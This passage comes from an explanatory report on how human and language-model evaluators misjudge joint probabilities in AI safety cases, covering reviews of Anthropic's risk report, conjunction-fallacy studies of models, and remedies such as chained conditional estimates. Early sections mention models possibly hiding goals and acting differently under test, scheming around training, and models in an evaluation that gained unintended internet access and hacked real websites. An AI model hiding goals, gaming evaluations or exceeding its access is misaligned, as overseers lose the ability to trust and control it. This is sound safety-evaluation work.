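| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them | Uncertain | Significant issues |
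| Limited abilities make serious harm very difficult | Agree | Significant issues |

METR could doubt one of the four general claims and still accept the verdict, because the verdict does not require all four to be true. A catastrophe would probably require dangerous goals and the ability to act on them. Even if the model could hide its goals, its limited abilities might still prevent serious harm. But these protections could fail together, because a more capable model might be better at both hiding its goals and carrying out a harmful plan.

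The second and third general claims are also linked. Finding no evidence of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them, and METR was uncertain about that. METR worried that the model might recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had assessed the model's abilities largely through a small survey of its own staff, which METR did not expect to detect worrying new abilities reliably. A separate METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), referred to METR's earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also admitted that it would have been less confident in the Opus 4.6 verdict if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

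In the table, METR agreed with the overall verdict but only mostly agreed about three of the routes, which looks like a conjunction fallacy. If the overall risk is very low, the risk along each route must be very low too, so a reviewer should be at least as sure about each route as about the total. This isn't clearly an error, because "little risk" on one route may be a stricter standard than "very low" risk overall, and METR's ratings may partly reflect its view of Anthropic's arguments. Without numbers, no one can tell whether the ratings are coherent.

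Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, divided misalignment into several kinds. It treated the risk from each as a product of three factors: how likely it is to occur, how much harm it would then do, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. But it described the results in words such as "low" and "very low".

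Anthropic acknowledged that many of the other claims in this argument would fail if the first one did. The first claim was that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic concluded that its claims about the eight routes implied a very low risk, but raised the rating to low because of its uncertainty. It later explained that this uncertainty came from recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

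Mowshowitz agreed with the rating of low, partly because Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than any of its parts. But he rejected the claim that the eight routes were sufficient. He argued that a developer who lists eight dangers and prepares for each has learned little about a ninth, because the defences were designed with those eight in mind.

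Mowshowitz also questioned whether Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic learned this only in a later review, which it began after events at another developer. Mowshowitz was commenting on his own initiative. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

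### No experiments with a known answer

No published experiment appears to have compared people's judgments of compound claims about an AI system's safety with a known joint probability. The closest substitutes are the reviews of Anthropic's and DeepMind's arguments. In them, experienced people judged connected safety claims, but nobody knows the correct answers and each review came from one team, so the reviews can't show whether evaluators overestimate the probability of such claims, or by how much.

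Bowkis and colleagues list as future work a related test in which AI agents would make predictions about sets of correlated events. The test would measure how well agents combine dependent probabilities, but not how well people do.

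## Language models as judges of joint probability

Language models already grade other models' answers in AI safety work, and researchers have begun to ask them how likely a step in a safety case is to fail. Their mistakes can affect a verdict that a system is safe under several conditions in two ways. A model that overlooks one kind of harmful answer when grading test conversations will probably overlook it under every condition, which makes the estimated probability of safety too high for each one. A model that judges the whole claim can make the same errors that people make with conjunctions.

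Models are easier to test than people because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. But the question and its answer may have been in the model's training data.

### Linda and Bob

Many textbooks and articles explain the Linda problem, so a model that solves it may simply have recognised it. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, by changing logically irrelevant details of conjunction problems and comparing each model's answers before and after.

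In one test, a solved example preceded each of 500 new problems. All the models did worse when the example was about someone called Bob than when it was the original Linda problem.

Another test used 400 problems in which the added detail fitted the description of the person. In one, Kai is a community leader who cares about preserving his cultural heritage. The models had to judge whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation organisations. They made fewer errors when Jiang and colleagues replaced the cultural preservation work with learning the ukulele. People also make more errors when the added detail fits the story, and safety reports contain many such details.

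The models also did better when the prompt named the fallacy or explained the correct reasoning. That helps only if whoever writes the prompt has already noticed that the question involves a conjunction.

### Five hundred right answers and five hundred wrong ones

These models are long out of date, but a similar weakness appeared in October 2026 in a new kind of model. Instead of writing text, TypeSafe AI's Jev picks from a list of options and gives each a probability, so other software can act on its output directly. One group of researchers has tested it as a detector of alignment failures in other models' outputs.

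Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, asked Jev whether it was more probable that a person had a certain occupation or that the person both had that occupation and belonged to an activist group. Jev answered the original task and an edited version 500 times each, with each order of the options used half the time. All its answers to the original were right, and all its answers to the edited version were wrong.

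The edited version still compared an occupation with the same occupation plus involvement in an activist group, so the correct reasoning was the same. The paper does not include the new wording, so readers cannot tell which feature of it caused the model's error.

Jev was also more confident when it was wrong. With two options, its confidence score is roughly twice the higher probability, minus one. In the edited task, its scores averaged 94% and 95% for the two orders. The probabilities that Jev gave to the correct answer in the original task imply scores of about 87% and 73%. Because the score is calculated from the same probabilities as the answer, it isn't a separate check on them.

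Because 500 responses to one question test only that question, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios, which varied in subject, wording, grammar, language and the plausibility of the added event. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses, slightly worse than chance. It was always right on 11 scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, swapping the options changed its answers from always wrong to always right.

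The 54% depends on which scenarios the researchers chose to write, so it doesn't predict how often Jev would misjudge safety claims. Choosing the wrong statement doesn't show how much a model overestimates a joint probability, either. Imperatrice and colleagues also caution that the contrast does not prove that Jev had memorised the original problem. But a developer who had screened Jev with only the original task would have found no errors.

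### Other models and other rules

Some general-purpose models rarely break the conjunction rule. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports violation rates in English of 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 10% for Mistral Large. The test had at most 50 items, so small differences between models mean little. An experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements and 58.5% of people's (cited in Jhang, 2026, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*).

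A model that obeys one rule can still be incoherent. Another test checked whether the probability a model gave kept moving in the right direction as a quantity in the question increased, and the five models in *OptimismBench* failed 28% to 33% of the items.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

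The overall probability must be an average of the probabilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, as in the earlier example of an assistant whose safety training had probably worked. The models' coherence on this test varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence was limited to particular questions and unrelated to how long a model reasoned. It was also a sign that the model's answer was factually wrong, so incoherent estimates are a good reason to recheck them.

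Language models seem to give less coherent probabilities when asked about joint events. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured the incoherence of models' stock forecasts as the profit someone could guarantee by betting against their probabilities. That profit rose when the researchers added questions about what two stocks would do together, or what one would do over several days. Some increase is expected, since each extra question adds a probability that may conflict with the others.

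### Remedies that made some answers worse

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning a model about bias reduces it, using three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Instructions to avoid bias greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on judgement tasks, which covered anchoring, base rates, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. None of these four is a conjunction task, so the result is only indirect evidence about joint probabilities.

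Instructions also did almost nothing to stop the order of two items from affecting which one the models chose, which matters to anyone using a model to compare two safety arguments. The choice depended on which item came first in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

Huang and colleagues then directly changed the numerical activations inside Llama and Qwen. They recorded the activations under prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, and took the average difference as the direction of the bias. Subtracting a multiple of that direction while the model was answering cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama did almost as well as before on 25 other benchmarks, but correcting Qwen's judgement biases lowered its scores by 19 points on average.

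It is doubtful that this procedure removed the bias specifically, because random directions also reduced biased answers, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance make a model less likely to give the biased answer. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

Another remedy comes from research on people, whose accuracy can improve when they average several of their own estimates. Jhang asked models for five estimates, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. One question described Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and recording birds, and asked how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. When asked for a single estimate, the model gave 2%. Its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average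 of 1.925%. Averaging barely changed the result because the five estimates were spread around the single estimate.

Jhang ran the main experiment on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-8B and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang specified 45 statistical tests in advance, on anchoring, hindsight, conjunctions and default options. Only one found an effect clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for an effect to matter, and that effect was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, requesting five estimates moved its answers about 10.7 points further from the correct 100%.

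One possible reason is that no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread pulls the average down. For example, estimates of 100%, 99%, 97%, 95% and 90% average 96.2%. Components of a safety claim are often close to certain, so the method could understate their probabilities. But Sonnet's error on the same task fell by 4.2 points with the method.

The five-estimate format had no confirmed effect on conjunctions. Asking about the components and the conjunction in one prompt, instead of separate prompts, helped a little. In four of the six configurations, it lowered the joint estimate relative to the less likely component by 2.3 to 3.4 points.

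In a later experiment, Jhang separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. Four smaller models solved problems with exact answers. Some problems required them to revise a probability using evidence, and others to combine rates given as either success rates or failure rates.

| Instruction to the model | Average error when revising a probability | Average error when combining rates |
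|---|---|---|
| Give one estimate | 5.05 points | 7.89 points |
| Work through the arithmetic | 0.76 points | 0.00 points |
| Give several estimates | 7.75 points | 0.08 points |
| Give several estimates with weights | 10.51 points | 2.13 points |

Asking for several weighted estimates doubled the error on the first kind of problem. It reduced the error on the second, but mostly because of one model. Telling the models to work through the arithmetic was best for both. But the problems supplied all the numbers the arithmetic needed, which safety reports rarely do.

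### A panel of fifty copies

Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini to estimate probabilities for their cyber safety case. Some of the safety case's claims are predictions, such as whether managers would really take a profitable system offline. Forecasters often handle such questions with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues used the copies in place of experts and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

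1. Each copy reads the question, with a summary of any earlier rounds, and gives a probability.
2. The program calculates the average and the standard deviation, which measures how far the answers are spread.
3. If the standard deviation is below ten percentage points, the panel stops. Otherwise, the copies see the group's statistics and individual answers and try again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure is a weighted average. Copies whose answers changed less between rounds get more weight.

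The panel was tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions appeared after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened, even though the humans had more recent information, sometimes by over six months.

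Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a likely event from an unlikely one. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the humans', so caution may explain part of its success. Each question concerned a single event, so the test did not show whether the panel can judge how likely several events are to happen together.

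Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters, or doubts, in the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them a 62% to 73% probability of being justified. It gave the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training, a probability of 19%. Over ten runs of the whole procedure, the standard deviations were only four to seven percentage points.

The panel judged each defeater separately, so its answers are consistent with a wide range of joint probabilities. It gave the most probable defeater a 73% chance of being justified, so the chance that none of the eight is justified is at most 27%. If the defeaters were independent, that chance would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expected developers to resolve most of these doubts before relying on the case.

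### What agreement between copies is worth

Barrett and colleagues regard the small variation between runs as an advantage, because human experts can differ widely and their reasons may be hard to check. A reproducible estimate lets an outsider repeat the procedure and see whether the developer reported it honestly. But reproducibility does not show that the estimate is accurate. A mistake that every copy makes will appear in all ten runs, just as Jev's 500 wrong answers to the edited task were perfectly reproducible.

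Two steps in the panel's procedure could also make agreement look more informative than it is. When copies are given each other's answers, those answers may converge without any new information about the question. A copy that repeats the same wrong answer in every round also gets more weight than one that corrects its answer.

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that they differ from one judge to the next. Suppose that each estimate is typically wrong by 20 points. If the errors of 50 judges are independent and have no common bias, their average will typically be wrong by 20 / √50, or about 2.8 points. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is:

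20 × √(0.5 + 0.5 / 50) ≈ 14.3 points

Even a million such judges would only reduce it to about 14.1, because the part of the error that they share never averages out.

Bowkis and colleagues' warning about AI agents with the same training also applies to these copies, although none of these studies measured how strongly such errors correlate in judgements of safety. Barrett and colleagues gave the copies different roles and set the model to vary its answers more than usual. This makes the estimates more diverse, but a copy in the role of an economist has no knowledge that the other copies lack. Jhang's five estimates depend on each other even more directly, because the model writes them in one response, where earlier estimates can influence later ones.

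A panel of different models, or of models and people, could make more varied errors. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts to their panel. But different models may have been trained on much of the same text, and panel members usually read the same safety report, with the same omissions.

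## Designing an evaluation that reduces these errors

Doctors, students and mock jurors have mostly judged joint probabilities to be higher than the product of their own component estimates. An obvious remedy is to have people consider the components before they judge the whole. Breaking a problem into parts often helps people with other tasks, and Arkes and colleagues expected it to help here when they gave a third survey to 64 obstetricians.

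### Asking for the components first

The survey used the same case of a baby in brow presentation. This time, 64 obstetricians estimated the chance that the baby would turn, and the chance of a vaginal delivery if it did, before judging the overall chance of success. Under the researchers' scoring rule, 45 of them (70.3%) still committed the conjunction fallacy, compared with 74.6% of the obstetricians who had judged the overall chance first. Their estimates of the overall chance exceeded the product of their two earlier estimates by 18.0 percentage points on average, compared with 12.8 in the group that had judged the overall chance first.

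The two surveys took place about six weeks apart, and doctors were not randomly assigned to them, so the comparison can't show that the new order made things worse. The groups were also so small that the surveys could have missed a fall of up to 20 points in the share of doctors who committed the fallacy. But the excess probably did not fall, because the published confidence intervals imply a difference between the groups of anywhere from no change to an increase of about 11 points.

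Asking people for the component estimates first does little if they then combine them in the wrong way. Only one physician in all three surveys gave the product as the joint estimate, even though many of the component estimates were round numbers such as 30% or 40%, which are easy to multiply. Most of Irvine's mock jurors who put a number on each element averaged the numbers.

### Keeping the components in view

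Nilsson and colleagues suspected that people find it too hard to multiply probabilities in their heads while also remembering the components. They tested this in their second experiment by randomly assigning 41 students to two groups. Every student saw 100 marbles drawn from each of four boxes, estimated the chance of drawing a coloured marble from each box, and then judged 15 combinations. They repeated this procedure until they had done it three times. During the judgements, one group could see their own component estimates on the screen, while the other had to remember them.

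| Joint estimates, average of three rounds | Components on screen | Components from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the truth | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Mean error | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| Share with a conjunction fallacy | 41% | 58% |

The display reduced the average overestimate by more than half. The difference in fallacies was small enough to be due to chance, but the other three differences were not.

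Some of the gain may have arisen because the group with the display happened to contain more careful students. In the first round, when the display could hardly have helped them yet, these students were already more accurate about single boxes, with a typical error of 0.09 compared with 0.16 for the other students.

The display also did not help everyone. In the last round, eight of the 20 students who had it committed the fallacy in fewer than 10% of their judgements, and six did so in more than 90%. Multiplication described the answers better than averaging for nine of the students with the display, but for only three of the 21 without it. Among students who averaged, those with the display were more consistent and committed the fallacy more often than those working from memory. A review form should therefore keep the component estimates visible, but this won't correct an evaluator who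 uses the wrong rule.

### Counting cases instead of stating probabilities

Another approach is to ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. A researcher can describe 200 women who resemble Linda and ask how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. According to Mellers (2001), Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer fallacies when they put their health-survey question in terms of frequencies, and later researchers found the same with Linda. Counting people makes it easier to see that every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. But Wedell and Moro compared the two kinds of question in several scenarios, including the bet on coloured dice, and found no systematic difference.

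An evaluator also needs an accurate number, and avoiding the fallacy doesn't guarantee one. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* (Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, 2024) tested whether frequencies help people work out joint probabilities. Frequencies do help with related problems, such as finding the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. A meta-analysis the paper cites found that 4% of people solved such problems when the figures were probabilities and 24% when they were frequencies.

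In one experiment, people received a medical or an economic problem with the numbers given as either probabilities or frequencies, and presented either as text or with one of four diagrams. Frequencies did not generally help people work out joint probabilities. They seemed to help with one kind of tree diagram and to hurt with a two-by-two table. The lack of a general benefit may be because a joint probability requires only one multiplication, while the mammogram problem requires a complicated formula that frequencies simplify.

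An evaluator could imagine 100 assistants with the same test record and estimate how many would meet the safety standard in English, then how many of those would also meet it in Portuguese. If the answers are 95 and 93, the estimated joint probability is 93%. The second number can't exceed the first, so this wording prevents the evaluator from putting the joint probability above the one for English, but both estimates could still be wrong.

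### Training and feedback

Learning how a situation works can reduce the conjunction fallacy. In *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018), Maguire, Moser and colleagues let participants learn about the mechanism behind a scenario that tends to produce the fallacy, and the effect weakened.

Maguire and colleagues think that people who choose the conjunction are judging how surprising an outcome would be, because they expect to learn from events, and that this is not usually bad reasoning. Four heads in a row suggest a biased coin, so they are more surprising than four heads followed by two tails, although the longer sequence is less probable. This may explain some of the answers, but it does not make them correct as probabilities. The conjunction rule still applies to an evaluator who is unsure how a system works and expects to learn more.

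Telling people only whether they were right may not be enough. *Adieu Bias* (2024), a study of reasoning training for French speakers, cites an experiment with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Minimal feedback did not significantly improve accuracy, and *Adieu Bias* concludes that people also need to learn how to reach the correct answer. The puzzle does not involve a conjunction, but the obstetricians may have had the same difficulty, since they had the components and did not multiply them. Explanation does not always work either. Most of Irvine's participants still did not multiply after reading a page about probability and taking a quiz.

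There is better evidence that training makes people's confidence in single estimates more accurate. Strigini reports that people become less overconfident when they receive feedback on their own record and coaching on how a feeling of certainty relates to a number. Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for this because their employers systematically score their forecasts and use the scores in deciding pay and promotion. In one study of nuclear safety, engineers received training and help from probability specialists before giving their estimates, and the researchers judged the results favourably.

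Safety evaluators could practise on probability problems about drawing marbles from boxes, where a trainer knows the right answer. They could learn to multiply probabilities and use conditional probabilities this way, but they would not learn how often an assistant that passes its tests in English fails in Portuguese.

### Correcting inconsistent answers afterwards

Software can also adjust estimates until they obey the laws of probability. Suppose an evaluator estimates the probabilities of two conditions as 0.95 and 0.70 and their joint probability as 0.80, which breaks the conjunction rule. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes, raises 0.70 to 0.75 and lowers 0.80 to 0.75.

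This correction lowers the total squared error of the three estimates, whatever the facts turn out to be. Each estimate's error is its distance from 1 if the statement proves true, or from 0 if it proves false. The error of the joint estimate alone may still increase, as it does here if the system is safe under both conditions.

But the correction stops as soon as the numbers are consistent, so it leaves the joint estimate at the highest value that the corrected components allow. If the conditions are independent and the evaluator's original component estimates were right, the correct joint estimate is 0.665, well below 0.75. The correction also wouldn't change an overestimate that already obeys the conjunction rule.

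Subtracting a fixed amount from every joint estimate can produce values that are inconsistent with the component probabilities. Suppose an evaluator gives components of 0.95 and 0.98 and a joint probability of 0.94. Subtracting 0.10 gives 0.84, but with those components the joint probability cannot be below 0.93. Strigini warns that some methods of correcting experts' confidence break the laws of probability in this way. The right amount to subtract is also unknown, since the size and even the direction of people's errors changed with how the task was framed.

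### Leaving the combination to a formula

These results suggest that evaluators should estimate each conditional probability in the chain and let a program multiply them. For example, an evaluator would estimate the probability that the assistant is safe in Portuguese, supposing tests had already established that it is safe in English. Strigini recommends a similar division of work, in which engineers supply what they know about a system and a statistician draws the inference.

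The questions have to be conditional because wrongly assuming independence can do serious harm. Stegmüller and colleagues describe the case of Sally Clark, who spent three years in prison after a court convicted her of murder following the deaths of two of her children in infancy. The court put the chance of one sudden infant death at about 1 in 8,500 and squared this to get about 1 in 72 million for two. But a second such death is more likely in a family that has already had one.

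Some indirect evidence supports using a formula. According to Strigini, simple formulas that add up weighted pieces of evidence tend, in many fields, to predict better than the experts whose judgements researchers used to set the weights. This is probably because a formula treats every case the same way. But the evidence supports using a formula only if it suits the task. A formula fitted to the judgements of an evaluator who averages probabilities would average them consistently and still overestimate the joint probability.

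Asking the questions in both orders can reveal inconsistent answers. An evaluator might give a probability of 0.95 that the system is safe in English and 0.98 that it is safe in Portuguese given that it is safe in English, for a product of 0.931. In the other order, the same evaluator might give 0.90 for Portuguese and 0.99 for English given Portuguese, for a product of 0.891. Both products estimate the probability that the system is safe in both languages, so they should be equal, and the evaluator needs to reconsider at least one of the four answers.

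Evaluators may be able to judge how some conditions are related but not others. Suppose three conditions each have a component probability of 0.95. With no information about dependence, the joint probability lies between 0.85 and 0.95. If the evaluator can say only that the second condition has a probability of 0.98 given the first, those two have a joint probability of 0.931. The program can then treat the pair as a single condition, which narrows the range for all three to between 0.881 and 0.931.

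### Whether many steps make the answer too low

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned against what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an outcome into many stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them and concludes that the outcome is nearly impossible. One of his examples was the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Trump won it, although even odds at each stage would have given him only a 1.6% chance.

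The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's objection, which is mainly that people multiply unconditional probabilities when each stage's probability should be conditional on the earlier stages. He argues that even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining that the early stages went well changes their minds less than seeing it happen would. They may also forget that the outcome could come about without all the listed stages. And since people prefer middling probabilities, anyone can make an outcome look improbable by adding stages.

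Yudkowsky had also criticised jefftk's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replies that he had used conditional probabilities. For example, he gave little weight to the risk that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap computers. He concedes that imagining such conditions is hard, which is a reason to trust the result less. He also admits that his first version included so many kinds of "other" failure that these alone came to 75%.

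jefftk still defends the method. Companies use it to predict what share of potential customers will complete every step towards a purchase, and he says that it works much better than guessing the overall share. That is a fair point in favour of multiplication, but companies can usually count how many people complete each step. An evaluator who has only impressions of each condition has less protection against middling estimates.

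Only part of the objection applies to a compound safety claim. The system must be safe under every condition, so the claim has no alternative route to being true. The chain also uses conditional probabilities, though evaluators may adjust them too little. Overly moderate estimates are a danger, however, and the danger grows with the number of conditions. Suppose each factor in the chain should be 0.99 and a cautious evaluator says 0.97. With four conditions, the product is 0.885 instead of 0.961. With 20 conditions, it is 0.544 instead of 0.818. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that moderate figures seem reasonable one at a time, so a reader may accept all of them and end up accepting a product that is far too low.

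Underestimating the probability that a system meets every safety condition can keep a safe system off the market, which is undesirable but puts no user at risk. It is more dangerous to underestimate the probability of a series of steps that leads to harm. A developer might argue that a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them. The tiny result would make the system look safer than it is.

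Evaluators can look for these errors by dividing the same claim in more than one way. One evaluator could judge it as 20 narrow conditions and a colleague as four broad ones. If the narrow version gives a much lower joint probability, its estimates may be too close to 50%, or the colleague may have overlooked something. Averaging the two results would hide the disagreement, so the reviewers should find out which estimates cause it.

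### Which combinations to test

A formula cannot make up for tests that leave out dangerous combinations. The assistant described earlier, with two languages, two tool settings and two types of user, has eight kinds of conversation. Each set of tests below covers four of them.

| Test | Changing one condition at a time | Covering every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, no tools, adult | English, no tools, adult |
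| 2 | Portuguese, no tools, adult | English, tools, child |
| 3 | English, tools, adult | Portuguese, no tools, child |
| 4 | English, no tools, child | Portuguese, tools, adult |

Changing one condition at a time covers nine of the 12 possible pairs of settings and misses Portuguese with tools, Portuguese with children, and tools with children. A different set of tests covers all 12 pairs with the same number of tests. Engineers call this approach combinatorial test design, and it saves more tests as the number of conditions grows.

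Strigini's controller has ten on-off inputs. Switching on one input at a time takes ten tests and never has two inputs on together, but six tests are enough to cover every on-off combination of every pair. All the inputs are off in the first test. The tester then switches each input on in three of the other five tests, choosing a different set of three for each input. There are exactly ten such sets. Any two sets share at least one test, so both inputs are on together at least once. Each set also includes a test that the other does not, so each input is on at least once while the other is off.

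Tests that cover every pair of settings can still miss a failure that requires three at once. For example, neither set in the table includes a Portuguese-speaking child with tools. Strigini recommends working out which classes of defect a set of tests could not detect, since this may be enough to remove the illusion that the testing is complete.

Testing an AI system also takes many conversations of each kind, because the system may fail only occasionally. Suppose a tester can run 1,200 conversations, and the assistant fails in 5% of those with a Portuguese-speaking child who uses tools and in no others. If the tester runs 300 conversations of each of the four kinds in either set, they will find no failures. If they run 150 of each of the eight kinds, they have a 99.95% chance of finding at least one. However, they learn less precisely how often each kind fails, because 150 conversations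 without a failure give a 95% upper limit of 2.0% on the failure rate, while 300 give about 1.0%.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two settings each make 1,024 kinds of conversation, so 1,200 tests would cover each kind little more than once. A tester could instead cover every pair of settings and use the remaining tests for the combinations that seem most dangerous.

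### Reviewers who look for doubts

Someone has to decide which combinations of conditions seem dangerous, and developers have blind spots about their own systems. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers both inside and outside the company search for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning. They suggest starting with the doubts that matter most to the argument, are most likely to be justified and take the least effort to resolve.

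This is a recommendation that Barrett and colleagues did not test on reviewers. Strigini reports that asking people why they might be wrong partly reduces overconfidence. He also argues that several experts should criticise one another's reasoning instead of just pooling their conclusions, because pooling does not remove a bias they all share. Groups can also drift into agreement, so reviewers should write down their doubts before they meet.

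Reviewers should write their own list of dangers before they read the developer's, so that its omissions can't mislead them. In the fault-tree experiments, students and mechanics who saw an incomplete list gave too little weight to what was missing. The experiments did not test whether writing a list first prevents this error.

Evaluators can also use separate lists to estimate roughly how many defeaters remain undiscovered. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 serious defeaters and another finds 10, with six on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defeaters. If the second reviewer also found half of all serious defeaters, there are about 20 in total. Together the two found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to notice the obvious defeaters and miss the obscure ones.

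Reviewers should test their doubts where they can. Naming a danger can make failure seem more likely even when nobody has learned anything new, so a long list of defeaters is not alone a reason to reject a claim. If reviewers suspect that a filter works badly in Portuguese, they will learn more by testing it on a few hundred conversations in Portuguese than by discussing how worrying the problem sounds.

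### A worked example

Suppose a developer narrows its claim about an assistant to adult users. The claim then has four conditions, one for each combination of two languages and two tool settings. Before testing, the developer and the evaluator agree on the highest acceptable failure rate, the number of tests and the joint probability required for approval. Testers then run 300 independent conversations under each condition, and the assistant passes them all.

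To find the 95% upper limit for one condition, the evaluator asks which failure rate, p, would give only a 5% chance of 300 clean tests:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0099

The limit is about 1.0%. In repeated use, the method gives a limit below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time.

With four conditions there are four chances to be wrong. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one limit is too low can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. To keep it at 5%, the evaluator divides the 5% by four and allows each limit a 1.25% chance of being wrong:

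(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.0125, so p = 0.0145

For all four limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to rise from 1.0% to about 1.5%. This method adds up the four chances of error, so it works even if the results for different conditions are dependent. To bring all four limits back to 1.0%, the testers would need about 436 clean conversations of each kind.

The narrower limit of 1.0% is enough if the developer will release the assistant only when all 1,200 conversations are clean. If the failure rate is above 1.0% for even one kind of conversation, the assistant has less than a 5% chance of passing the 300 tests of that kind, and so of being released. The evaluator needs the wider limits when reporting on each kind separately, for example because the developer might release the assistant only for the kinds that passed.

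Neither limit comes near the standard of fewer than one harmful answer in ten thousand conversations. To show with 95% confidence that one condition meets the standard, testers would need about 30,000 conversations with no harmful answers. To show it for four conditions together, they would need about 44,000 in each condition. So suppose the claim is only that the failure rate is below 1.5% in every condition.

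A 95% limit also does not mean the claim is 95% likely to be true, because that likelihood depends on what the evaluator believed before the tests and on whether the test conversations resemble real ones. Here, two reviewers independently doubt the resemblance because the developer's staff wrote the test conversations. The evaluator shares this doubt and gives each condition a component probability of 0.95.

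The doubt applies to all four conditions at once. If the assistant proved safe in real English conversations without tools, the staff's conversations would look more realistic, and the evaluator would be more confident about the other conditions. The evaluator therefore gives 0.95 for the first condition and 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99 for the others, each given safety under all the earlier ones. The program multiplies these and compares the result with the range that the components allow:

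| Method | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible with four components of 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Product if the conditions are independent | 0.815 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities | 0.912 |
| Highest possible with four components of 0.95 | 0.95 |

If approval requires a joint probability of 0.90, the claim passes, but only because of the evaluator's view of how the conditions are related. That view wouldn't affect the decision if the range of possible joint probabilities were entirely above or entirely below 0.90. Since 0.90 lies inside the range, the reviewers should concentrate on the shared doubt. The developer could test the assistant on a sample of real conversations, which might raise all four component probabilities. If each reached 0.975, the claim would pass however the conditions were related.

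The evidence for the parts of this procedure is uneven:

| Part of the procedure | Tested on people or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Testing all four combinations and calculating joint limits | Follows from mathematics, if the test conversations are independent and representative |
| Reviewers list doubts before seeing the developer's list | Inferred from experiments that showed the problem but did not try the remedy |
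| Asking about 100 imaginary assistants | Partly tested: similar wording reduced fallacies in some studies but gave no general advantage in calculating joint probabilities |
| Keeping earlier estimates on the screen | Tested on 41 students who judged marbles |
| Asking for conditional probabilities in a chain | Inferred from probability theory |
| Letting a program multiply the answers | Inferred from people's failure to multiply, with indirect support from research on formulas |

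The conditional questions most need testing with people, because the answers to them determine whether the claim passes in this example. The students' marbles came from separate boxes, so that experiment can't show how well people judge dependence. A researcher could make the contents of several boxes dependent by filling them according to one hidden coin toss, then compare evaluators' chained answers with the correct joint probability.
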